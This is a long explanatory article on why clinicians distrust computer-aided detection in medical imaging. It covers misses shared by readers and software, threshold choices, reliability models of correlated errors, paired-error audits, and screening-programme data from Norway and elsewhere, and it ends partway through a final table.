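# Why clinicians distrust computer-aided detection: misses shared with human readers and obvious misses

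## How detection software is used and what counts as a miss

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks or scores suspected disease on a medical image, such as a tumour on a breast X-ray, a nodule on a chest scan or bleeding in the brain. The term dates from programs that relied largely on hand-designed rules, but it also covers today's deep-learning tools, which learn from large collections of labelled images and which hospitals usually call AI. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

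Clinicians complain about two kinds of misses by detection software. First, it often misses the lesions that people also overlook, so it is least helpful on the cases where readers most need it. Second, it occasionally misses a lesion that any trained person would see, which makes its other results hard to believe. Neither complaint settles whether the software is worth using, since it also finds disease that people miss. There is also the opposite risk that people trust it too much.

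### One mammogram, four outcomes

In breast screening, a reader, usually a radiologist, interprets a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software analyses the same image and either flags it or does not. If the woman has a small cancer, both, only one or neither may flag it. If neither does, she gets a normal result. A failure to flag disease that is present is a miss, or false negative. When the reader and the software both fail on the same case, it is a shared miss.

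Rates need more than one woman. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have breast cancer, slightly more than a real programme would usually see. These invented counts sort the 100 cancers:

| | Software flags | Software does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Reader does not flag | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a tool flags, here 80% for each. The rescue rate is the share of the reader's misses that the software flags, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the two failed independently, the software would flag 80% of the reader's misses, leaving 4 shared misses instead of the actual 12. The first complaint is about correlated misses, which are misses that coincide more often than they would if the reader and software failed independently.

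Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, is more hopeful. He gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%, and argued that the radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed, because human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Testing his claim requires a case-by-case comparison, because the overlap between their misses can't be worked out from the two percentages. Out of 100 nodules, the radiologist might miss all 5 that the tool missed, or none of them.

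The other 9,900 women in the invented programme have no cancer. If the reader recalls 320 of them and correctly leaves 9,580 alone, specificity, the share of disease-free cases left unflagged, is about 97%. The reader recalls 400 women in total, or 4% of those who came. Of these, 80 have cancer, so the positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 20%. Even a reader with high specificity recalls mostly healthy women, because they far outnumber women with cancer.

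### From a score to a flag

Most current tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Transpara, a commercial system for mammograms, scores each examination on a scale up to 10, the most suspicious. Some cancers look much like normal tissue and score low, while some harmless tissue scores high, so no threshold completely separates the two. Lowering the threshold flags more of the low-scoring cancers but also more healthy women.

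Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, pooled results for Transpara at several thresholds. With the threshold at 3, false alarms made up about 72% of all examinations and misses 0.02%. At 9, false alarms fell to about 11% and misses rose to 0.12%. Because these are percentages of everyone screened, 0.12% means 12 missed cancers in 10,000 examinations. Only about 60 to 100 of those women have cancer, so at this threshold the software misses very roughly one cancer in eight, or even one in five.

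A cancer that scores 8 is therefore a miss at a threshold of 9 and a detection at 7. Developers and researchers set the threshold in quite different ways, and the choice deserves as much attention as the tool. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists the methods used in 13 screening studies. Several used the vendor's default. A Swedish group picked a score in advance that would clear about half of all examinations. A Turkish group tuned its threshold on the same images it then used for the test, which tends to make the results look better than they are. An American group set its threshold just low enough to include every cancer that radiologists had found in a separate set of images, which guards only against missing cancers that people can already find.

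Two of the 13 studies set no threshold and showed radiologists the software's marks and scores. Without a threshold, a software miss is harder to define, because a radiologist may respond to a middling score or ignore it.

### Who else looks at the image

The cost of a software miss depends mostly on how much human reading remains.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, uses the term "concurrent reading" when the software's marks are available at any time while the clinician interprets the image. If the software misses a lesion, the clinician can still find it. The risk is that the clinician searches less carefully where there are no marks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the software when it is wrong, whether it has marked an area or left it unmarked. Some writers use a separate term, automation complacency, for misplaced trust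 in the absence of marks.

In what the FDA calls "second reader" use, a human reader first interprets the image unaided, then sees the software's marks and may change the decision. The marks appear too late to influence the unaided search, so a software miss does harm only if the reader had noticed the lesion and then dismisses it because it was not marked.

Detection software can serve as an extra check after human readers have finished. Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two people judge every image. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes the practice in Norway, where a consensus or arbitration step usually follows if either radiologist flags the examination. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two readers judged each mammogram and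 a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's results. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the image, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions displayed. When the software misses a cancer in this scheme, the woman has still had the full human reading she would have had without it.

Other tools move urgent scans up the reading queue. The FDA (2020) defines triage and notification software as a product that alerts a designated list of clinicians to time-sensitive images. If the software misses a brain haemorrhage, it sends no alert and the scan keeps its usual place in the queue. A radiologist still reads the scan, but the diagnosis is delayed.

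In some screening schemes, the software replaces one of the two human readers. If the remaining reader flags a lesion that the software missed, the case normally goes to another human, who may confirm or overrule the finding. If the reader misses it too, the case is closed. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* compares two versions of this scheme. In one, a case is settled whenever the reader and the software agree. In the other, it is settled only when they agree not to recall the woman. This difference affects false alarms but not shared misses, because under both versions a woman is sent home if the reader and the software both miss her lesion.

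In the invented programme, the reader and the software both missed 12 cancers. Under ordinary double reading, a second radiologist would have looked at those 12 images and might have caught a few. But the 8 cancers that the software flagged and the reader missed now get another look. Whether it is better to use the software in place of a second radiologist depends on which would catch more of the first reader's misses.

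Detection software can sort examinations into low and high risk. In the strictest version, an examination with a low score is reported as normal and no human reads it. Sossavi and colleagues found that such schemes removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading. A cancer that scores below the threshold goes undetected until it causes symptoms or the woman attends her next screening. Some simulated schemes also recall the highest-scoring examinations automatically. The Swedish MASAI trial was less strict, with at least one radiologist reading every examination. Those scoring 1 to 9 had one reader and those scoring 10 had two, and the software's marks were shown only for scores of 8 or higher. A cancer with a low score therefore had one chance of being detected by a human, where previously it had two.

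EDITH, a trial that began in England in November 2026, is comparing these last arrangements with standard practice. The ISRCTN trial registry lists a planned size of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, each of which will run all three arms: two human readers, software in place of the second reader, and software for triage. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the Xinhua news agency that at least one radiologist will read every image. The trial can therefore measure the effect of going from two human readers to one, but not from one to none.

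### How anyone learns that a miss happened

On the day of the reading, nobody knows which women have cancer. Proof comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, and the women who have biopsies in a screening programme are mostly those who were recalled. If the reader alone decides on recall in the invented programme, the 80 cancers the reader flags become screen-detected cancers. Doctors diagnose the other 20 later. Those diagnosed before the next scheduled screening are interval cancers, and the rest are found at that screening or after it.

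Suppose a researcher counts only the 80 cancers that the reader found. The software flagged 72 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 90% when the true figure is 80%. The 8 cancers that only the software flagged look like false alarms, and the 12 shared misses are not counted, so the reader seems to have missed nothing. Such a study cannot test the first complaint. Of the six studies in Zeng and colleagues' review that reported the software's sensitivity, two counted only screen-detected cancers; the other four also counted interval cancers, with one or two years of follow-up.

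The same caution applies to single percentages. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to give a second reading only to high-scoring examinations. This could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The 2.7% includes only cancers that Norwegian radiologists had already found, so it leaves out any that both the radiologists and the software overlooked.

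Some interval cancers found during follow-up grow quickly after the screening, and nobody could have seen them on the earlier image. If a study includes them as misses, it counts an error against both the reader and the software, which makes their errors look more alike than they are. Researchers address this with retrospective review, in which radiologists re-examine the old image, knowing where the cancer later appeared, and judge whether it was visible. The British programme has formal grades for this, and the GEMINI panel used them as its standard for recall, which included subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious findings.

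Such judgements also decide what counts as an obvious miss, which is a lesion that readers consider plainly visible but the software fails to flag. Lesions look plainer in hindsight, so it matters whether the people judging them knew where to look. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that a radiologist who sees a silly mistake may conclude that "the AI is not smart" and dismiss it. Her example was a false alarm, but the second complaint is based on the assumption that an obvious miss has the same effect.

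Two other kinds of failure are hard to classify. Software can flag a breast that contains a cancer but mark the wrong spot, which is a success if the study scores whole examinations and a miss if it scores lesions. It can also fail to process an image. Zeng and colleagues found that researchers seldom report either failure. Studies may exclude unusable images from the analysis. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, covers only the 94.7% of mammograms that had adequate image data, so the rest count as neither detections nor misses.

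### Live use, silent running and reruns of old images

In live use, the software's output affects the care of real patients, as in GEMINI, MASAI and EDITH. Live studies can show how radiologists respond to the software, including whether they trust it too much or too little, and a randomised trial can compare patients screened with the software to similar patients screened without it. Live studies are slow and large because cancer is rare among people who attend screening. The FDA accepts in its guidance that a field test may therefore be impractical.

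In prospective silent running, the software scores new images as they arrive, but nobody caring for the patients sees the results. This tests the software on current scanners and an ordinary mix of patients. It cannot show what a radiologist would have done with the software's flags.

Most of the evidence comes from reruns, in which researchers apply the software to stored images whose outcomes they already know. Nine of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected were reruns. A rerun can cover hundreds of thousands of examinations, with years of follow-up already on file. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulates three ways of using one tool on 249,402 Danish mammograms. Reruns are weakest where the software disagrees with the original reader. A real programme would send such a case to another person, but in a rerun the researchers have to supply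 that person's decision. Several studies used the original arbitration result or, where there had been none, the original second reader's opinion. If that second reader, who never saw the software's flag, also missed the cancer, the simulation counts the flag as useless, although in live use it might have prompted a closer look.

In reader experiments, radiologists interpret stored images with and without the software, usually in a laboratory and from a set with far more disease than they would see at work. When readers see the same cases twice, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases. It also warns that adding diseased or difficult cases will probably change how readers perform. Radiologists search differently when they expect cancer in every third image than when they expect it in fewer than one in a hundred.

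## A reliability model of one reader and one detection tool

In the invented screening programme, the reader and the software missed the same 12 cancers, three times as many shared misses as there would have been if they failed independently. Engineers had met the same problem in computing. To protect aircraft and railway signals from programming errors, some manufacturers had separate teams write different versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed this practice in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and concluded that engineers could not assume independent failures. They had to find out how often the versions failed together, which was hard.

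Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, at City University, London, then applied the same thinking to mammography in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). They treated a reader and a detection tool as two parts of one system. The tool was of the older kind, which marked a copy of the mammogram. They considered only women who have cancer, so the only possible failure was a miss. They hoped to predict how many cancers the pair would miss in ordinary screening, which trials could not show directly because a high share of the trials' cases were cancers.

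### Repetition and diversity

A second look at an image can help for two reasons. The first is the gain from repetition. Some misses are chance lapses, so looking again can catch them, even if the same person does it. A tired reader who passes over a mass at the end of the day would probably notice it the next morning.

Other misses are systematic. A reader who always takes a certain faint distortion for normal tissue will miss it on every reading. Finding it takes another reader or a tool with different weaknesses. Engineers call the benefit of such differences "diversity". Strigini and colleagues pointed out that a tool could be very useful if it was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest, even if it was much worse at most others.

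Their first model follows the manufacturer's instructions and uses the tool as a "second reader". A woman with cancer is recalled only if the reader or the tool notices the cancer and the reader then judges it suspicious. The tool helps only with noticing, so if a reader dismisses one in ten of the cancers they examine, one in ten will go undetected even if the tool marks every cancer.

Suppose the reader overlooks a cancer, x, with probability r(x), and the tool fails to mark it with probability m(x). Both probabilities might be close to 0 for a large, sharp-edged mass and close to 1 for a faint distortion in dense tissue. The reader searches without seeing the tool's marks, so neither affects the other's chance of detecting x. The chance that both miss it is therefore r(x) × m(x).

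The rate for all cancers is the average of this product. But the average of a product usually differs from the product of the two averages, and statisticians call the difference the covariance. This gives the model's central formula:

P(both miss) = P(reader misses) × P(tool misses) + cov(r, m)

The first term on the right is the rate we would expect if the reader and the tool missed cancers independently. The covariance is positive if cancers that are harder than average for the reader also tend to be harder than average for the tool, and negative if they tend to be easier for the tool. A reader and a tool that never influence each other can still have correlated misses, because some images are harder for both.

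### A thousand cancers and two tools

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cancers are easy and 200 are hard. The reader misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Tool A has the same miss rates. Tool B misses 42.5% of the easy cancers but 30% of the hard ones. For simplicity, assume that the reader recalls every woman whose cancer the tool flags.

| | Cancers | Reader misses | Tool A misses | Reader and A both miss | Tool B misses | Reader and B both miss |
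|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 340 | 17 |
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 60 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 130 | 400 | 65 |

The reader and tool A each miss 200 of the 1,000 cancers, or 20%. If they failed independently, they would both miss 40 cancers, or 4%, and tool A would flag the other 160 of the reader's misses, a rescue rate of 80%. They actually both miss 130 cancers, or 13%, nearly all of them hard, so tool A flags only 70 of the reader's 200 misses, a rescue rate of 35%. The covariance of their misses is the actual shared miss rate minus the rate expected under independence, or 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09.

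Tool A has the same strengths and weaknesses as the reader, so all of its benefit comes from repetition. If the same reader looked again with no memory of the first attempt, they would also recover about 70 of the 200.

Tool B misses twice as many cancers as tool A, but the reader also misses only 65 of them. This is fewer than the 80 that independence predicts, so the covariance is slightly negative (−0.015). Tool B's rescue rate is 67.5%. A reader using tool B misses half as many cancers as a reader using tool A.

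Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to rank second readers. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, make the same argument about AI advisers in general: a weaker model that makes up for a particular expert's weaknesses may help that expert more than a stronger one. But if a clinic has no human read the images that the tool leaves unflagged, tool A is clearly better, with 200 misses against 400. The example also ignores false alarms, and tool B would be useless if it found the hard cancers by flagging half of all healthy women.

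Developers could try to build something like tool B. In a later handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest making a tool more sensitive to the types of cancer that readers often miss. It could then be less sensitive to other types, which would reduce false alarms, and developers might even adjust it to each reader. Software engineers had tried a similar approach by requiring separate teams to use different programming languages and testing methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes a model of this practice in which the benefit depends on a covariance, which could in principle be negative.

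A well-matched reader and tool gain less from being combined when one is much better than the other. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) combined the scores of a middling radiologist, chosen from 12, with those of Transpara, the commercial mammogram software. Every combination beat the radiologist alone, but none beat the software alone. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.45 on images with cancer and 0.29 on images without, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Calculations that assumed no correlation misestimated the pair's performance.

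### When the tool changes the reader

Strigini and colleagues' first model required readers to search as carefully with the tool as without it, and to judge a lesion by the same standard whether they or the tool had noticed it first. The researchers doubted that real readers would behave this way. The instructions told readers to search the image unaided first, but nothing in the clinic forced them to, and looking at the image and the tool's marks together is quicker.

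Readers may not experience noticing and judging as separate steps, so a researcher can't easily tell which step failed. It was also unclear whether anyone could estimate the covariance in practice.

The second model drops these assumptions. It splits the reader's failures according to what the tool did:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds) + P(reader fails | tool fails) × P(tool fails)

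The vertical bar means "given that". The reader makes the final decision, so the pair fails whenever the reader fails. The formula allows for any influence of the tool on the reader, including none.

The paper illustrates it with invented numbers of a realistic size:

| | Share of cancers in screening | Tool misses | Reader misses when the tool succeeds | Reader misses when the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
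| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 cancers, this reader misses 189. Suppose the developers can cut the tool's misses to a tenth of their current number, but only for one type of cancer. If they choose the easy type, the tool flags about 57 more cancers and the reader's misses fall from 189 to 187. If they choose the hard type, the tool flags about 37 more and the reader's misses fall to 171. The reader catches easy cancers nearly as often when the tool misses them, so extra flags on them prevent few misses.

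This reader would still miss 166 cancers with a perfect tool, because they miss 14% of easy cancers and 40% of hard ones even when the tool flags them.

The miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were hard, instead of 10%, the same reader and tool would miss 235 out of 1,000. A hospital with a different mix of cases would therefore be wrong to expect the trial's miss rate in its own clinic. The authors proposed measuring the failure rates separately for each type of cancer, then weighting them by how common each type is in the clinic. This works only if the reader behaves the same way in the trial and the clinic. They warned that readers might become more complacent as they got used to the tool, or better at spotting its failures.

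The reader misses 90% of hard cancers when the tool fails and 40% when it succeeds, but this difference alone does not show that the marks help. The hard group might include fairly hard cancers, which the reader and the tool both usually find, and very hard ones, which both usually miss. The same percentages could then appear even if the reader ignored every mark, in which case improving the tool would achieve nothing. Strigini and colleagues recognised this problem. One way to separate the two explanations is to show readers the same cancers with and without the marks. British researchers later did this, and their experiments suggested that readers did worse on cancers the tool had left unmarked.

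### Why misses coincide

In practice, the tool's misses overlapped with those of human readers. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) found that a commercial tool had correctly marked the cancer in only 314 (42%) of 741 cases where an unaided reader missed it. There are at least three possible reasons for such an overlap, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

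A reader and a detection tool will both miss a finding that the image doesn't show. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called polyps. If a polyp sits behind a fold and the camera never shows it, neither the doctor nor software that analyses the video can detect it, so r(x) and m(x) in the first model are both 1. More training for either of them wouldn't help, but *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* notes that a wider-angle camera view can reduce such blind spots.

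Some polyps are missed because they never come into view, but it is hard to say how many. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, reports that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. That figure combines two kinds of miss. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* explains that a doctor may fail to expose part of the bowel lining, or may have the polyp on the screen and not recognise it. Software can help only when the polyp is on the screen.

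Some breast cancers are occult, meaning they leave no visible sign on the mammogram. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that 6 of the 30 cancers in a follow-up experiment were probably occult. They had chosen many cancers that the tool missed, so the share of occult cancers in ordinary screening may be quite different.

A second possible reason is that people and software rely on similar visual cues. If both look for a dense mass with a jagged edge, both will have trouble with a cancer without one. The evidence is mixed. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compared radiologists with deep-learning software on altered mammograms. For soft-tissue lesions, the software relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas they found most suspicious. For microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer, the comparison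 was inconclusive.

Radiologists and the tool may also have different weaknesses. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied 26 cancers on which a commercial tool and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the tool missed had a median size of 9 mm, while the 11 that a radiologist missed had a median size of 21 mm. A tool that finds large cancers radiologists overlook, and misses mainly small ones they can find, would complement them well. But the sample is small, and because it includes only disagreements, the study can't show how common it is for the tool and the radiologists to miss the same cancer.

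A reader and a tool can use different cues and still miss the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programs that work in different ways can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, a radiologist who looks for a cancer's outline and software that analyzes its texture may both miss a small cancer hidden by dense tissue.

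The third possible reason is the training data. Deep-learning software learns from labelled images, and a cancer is labelled correctly only if someone has found it. If everyone missed a cancer and the follow-up was too short to reveal it, the image may be labelled healthy. The software would then learn to ignore similar images.

Training sets that could have this effect are easy to find. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, adapted two existing models to Australian images using 856 cancers. At least 729 came from women whose cancer the screening programme had found, and radiologists marked the lesions in all 856. Alberdi and colleagues had warned in their handbook chapter that a tool designed to copy expert readers may help most on the cases where readers least need help.

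The idea that such labels cause shared misses is still conjecture, and one result from the same Australian study suggests otherwise. Before the adaptation, the better of the two models was 10 to 14 percentage points less sensitive to cancers that two radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening than to other cancers. Afterwards the gap was 6 to 7 points. If training on cancers that people had found made software miss the same cancers people do, the gap should have grown. But the set also included cancers that radiologists had overlooked once and found later, and the models may have learned from these what people tend to miss. A better test would be to train two copies of the same software, one with such cancers and one without, and compare their rescue rates.

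Missing information is the best established of the three explanations, at least in the sense that it does happen. Shared cues are plausible for some lesions and doubtful for others. The effect of labels is the least tested but may be the easiest to fix, because developers can add cancers that people found late.

The handbook chapter adds a different kind of explanation for shared misses, based on the second model. When the tool does not mark a cancer, the missing mark may itself lead the reader to dismiss the cancer. Comparing the tool with unaided readers would not reveal misses shared for this reason, so a hospital has to look for them separately.

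### Measuring overlap in one hospital

A published rescue rate may not apply to a hospital with different scanners, patients and readers. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a tool. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it in a hospital. They wrote it for language models, which give diagnoses in words, but the method would also suit detection software.

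In a paired-error audit, clinicians first record their judgement on each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard it chose in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. The hospital reports the counts separately for different kinds of cases, because the totals may look acceptable even when the clinician and the model are both wrong on a dangerous number of the most serious cases.

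In the paper's worked example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, so the actual 15 is 2.1 times the expected number. The paper suggests that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2.

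That rule seems too strict to use alone. In the example, the hospital would reject a model that is right in 80 of the 95 cases where the clinician is wrong, and so could correct 84% of the clinician's errors (the rescue rate). The rule is also hard to apply with few cases. By the paper's calculation, even if the errors were independent, a model would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. The rescue rate is easier to estimate. With 95 clinician errors, the 95% confidence interval around 84% runs from about 76% to 90%. A hospital could use the rescue rate to judge the likely benefit, and the ratio to see how much it loses because the errors overlap.

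For detection software, the hospital has to adapt the method by calculating the expected overlap among diseased cases alone, because only people with the disease can be missed. Suppose that the 1,000 cancers in the earlier example came from 100,000 women. The reader and tool A each miss 200 cancers, or 0.2% of all the women. Multiplying those two rates would predict less than one shared miss instead of 40, so almost any tool would appear to miss the same cancers as the reader more often than chance predicts. Healthy women belong in a separate comparison of false alarms.

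Collecting enough cancers would take time because, at usual cancer rates, a hospital needs to screen at least 100,000 women to find 1,000 cancers, and then wait for the interval cancers to appear. Hospitals could pool their cases, but each would then learn less about its own readers. Silent running is a natural way to collect the data.

An audit of unaided readers measures only how many misses the software could correct. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians who can see the model's output, and to send disagreements to a second clinician for an independent judgment. They would also repeat the audit after every major update. An update could raise the software's overall sensitivity but lower its rescue rate if it helped the software find many more of the easy cancers that readers already catch but made it slightly worse at finding the hard ones they miss.

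## Norwegian and Australian screening: do software and readers miss the same cancers?

Few hospitals see enough cancers to measure how often software and readers miss the same ones, but national screening programmes have records of thousands. BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either flags it, a consensus meeting decides on recall. The national cancer registry has nearly complete records of breast cancer, including interval cancers, so the programme is well suited to testing software on past mammograms.

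Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran Transpara on screening images from the county of Rogaland from 2010 to 2018. They counted only the top score, 10, as a flag. The software flagged 880 of 949 screen-detected cancers (93%) but only 122 of 305 interval cancers (40%). It also flagged 9% of the examinations of women without cancer.

In all, the software missed 252 of the 1,254 cancers, or 20%. If its misses had been independent of the radiologists', it would have missed about 20% of the interval cancers, or about 61. It missed 183, three times as many.

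The gap also appeared with a different tool, Vara, on images from ten Norwegian centres. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) found that the 10% of examinations that Vara scored highest contained 93% of 5,977 screen-detected cancers but 38% of 1,812 interval cancers.

The gap varies between hospitals. Transpara gave its top score to 95% of screen-detected cancers and 43% of interval cancers in Stavanger, compared with 86% and 46% in Bergen (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*).

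### One radiologist's misses and a pair's

These comparisons are between the software and two radiologists plus a consensus meeting. A radiologist working alone misses more cancers, and the Rogaland counts show how the software performed on the cancers that one radiologist missed.

For 215 of the screen-detected cancers, one radiologist flagged the cancer and the other missed it. The software gave 194 of these (90%) its top score, nearly the same share as for the cancers that both radiologists flagged (93%). The radiologists had not overlooked every interval cancer. Of these, 41 had been flagged by at least one radiologist, but either those at the meeting decided against recall or further tests found nothing.

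By these counts, one radiologist missed on average about 388 of the 1,254 cancers. With its top score as the threshold, the software flagged about 205 of those (53%), while the other radiologist flagged about 124 (32%).

The comparison favours the software, which flagged 9% of healthy women while the first radiologist flagged 2.4%. Koch and colleagues also raised the software's threshold until the two had the same specificity. Sensitivity was then 68.3% for the software and 68.6% for the first radiologist, and the software would have flagged fewer of the cancers the radiologist missed than it did at the original threshold. Even so, the complaint about shared misses looks weaker for a radiologist who works alone than for a programme that already uses two radiologists.

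### Cancers that were not there to see

Interval cancers that were not yet visible at screening would exaggerate the overlap. The tumour types suggest that this happened in Norway, since the cancers that both software and readers missed were more often of kinds that grow quickly. Among the interval cancers that the software in Hovda and colleagues' study placed in the lowest 70% of scores, 39% were of the highest grade, meaning that the cells looked most abnormal, compared with 25% of those in the top 3%. Triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many treatments target, made up 19% of the low-scoring group (some of them also of the highest grade) and 7% of the high-scoring group.

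Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* Four breast radiologists reviewed the screening images for 120 of the 122 Rogaland interval cancers with a top score, using the later diagnostic images and the software's marks. The software had marked the right place in 93 cases (78%), usually in only one of the two views of the breast. But the reviewers judged the screening image to be normal in 37 of those 93, and in another 31 they saw only a non-specific change that would probably not have led to recall. The other 25 cancers, 21% of the 120, were visible enough to suggest that they could have been detected earlier.

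The share of the 305 interval cancers that the software can be said to have rescued therefore depends on what counts as a rescue:

| What counts as a rescue | Interval cancers | Share of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 122 | 40% |
| Top score and a mark in the right place | 93 | 30% |
| The same, with at least a non-specific change at the site | 56 | 18% |
| The same, but visible enough to suggest earlier detection | 25 | 8% |
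| The same, but plainly abnormal | 13 | 4% |

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) found almost the same figure for the third row, 19%, in an earlier Swedish review of 429 interval cancers, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*

The lower rows understate the rescue rate because they count only visible cancers as rescues but divide by all interval cancers. The reviewers did not look at the 183 interval cancers with lower scores, so nobody knows how many visible ones the software missed. The reviewers also knew where each cancer had appeared.

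A smaller Swiss study avoided both problems. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists the screening images of women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists did not see the software's results or know where the cancers were. The software could process 119 of the interval cancers. The radiologists would have recalled 37 of these women and saw no reason to recall the other 82.

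The software, iCAD's ProFound AI, gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the 37 visible cancers and 13% of the other 82. The paper reports the same 13% for women without breast cancer, so the software did about as well as chance on cancers that the radiologists could not see. At this threshold it flagged a quarter of all the interval cancers, a total that hides its better result on the ones a radiologist could have caught. Lowering the threshold to 25 raised the shares to 73% of the visible cancers and 34% of the others.

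Usually only a minority of interval cancers are visible on the earlier screening mammogram, although the proportion depends on who judges. The Swiss radiologists put it at 31%. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, a British study, classed 13% as missed and gives about 20% for the national programme. When software is rerun on old mammograms, most of the cancers that both it and the human readers missed may therefore be ones that no reader could have been expected to find on those images.

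### Cancers that only the software flags

Reruns are also biased against the software. If it flags a cancer that no radiologist flagged, that cancer counts in its favour only if it is found some other way, and soon enough for the study to include it. The same is true of the 8 cancers that only the software flagged in the invented programme.

Many cancers are found too late for a study with short follow-up to count them. Koch and colleagues had the previous screening image for 745 of the Rogaland women with screen-detected cancer. The software had given 312 of those images (42%) its top score, usually two years before diagnosis. A study that followed women only until their next screening would have counted those flags as false alarms. Some probably were, in that the cancer was not yet visible and the software had reacted to something else. But the study would also have left out the other 433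 women, some of whom had a cancer that both the software and the readers missed. Longer follow-up therefore adds cancers that both missed as well as cancers that only the software flagged. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023), an Australian rerun, counted the cancers found at the next round as well as the interval cancers.

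German researchers removed part of the bias by acting on the software's flags. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the results from the software, Transpara. Every examination to which Transpara gave a top score then went to the consensus meeting, along with those the radiologists had flagged. The screening programme found 115 cancers, including 10 found only because of the software and 13 that the software had missed.

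In a rerun of the same images, those 10 cancers would have looked like false alarms unless they were diagnosed later. The radiologists would have found all 105 known cancers and the software 92. Because the meeting followed up the software's flags, the total rose to 115 cancers, of which the pair of radiologists found 105 and the software 102.

The German study could not count shared misses, because it classed a woman as healthy if nobody recommended further tests. By that definition the radiologists and the software together had a sensitivity of 100%.

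Cancers found by another kind of imaging give a fairer count. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers that developed in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. In South Korea, such women often have an ultrasound scan along with their mammogram, so a cancer can be found even if nobody notices it on the mammogram.

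| | Software flagged | Software missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found on mammogram | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologists missed on mammogram | 66 | 145 | 211 |
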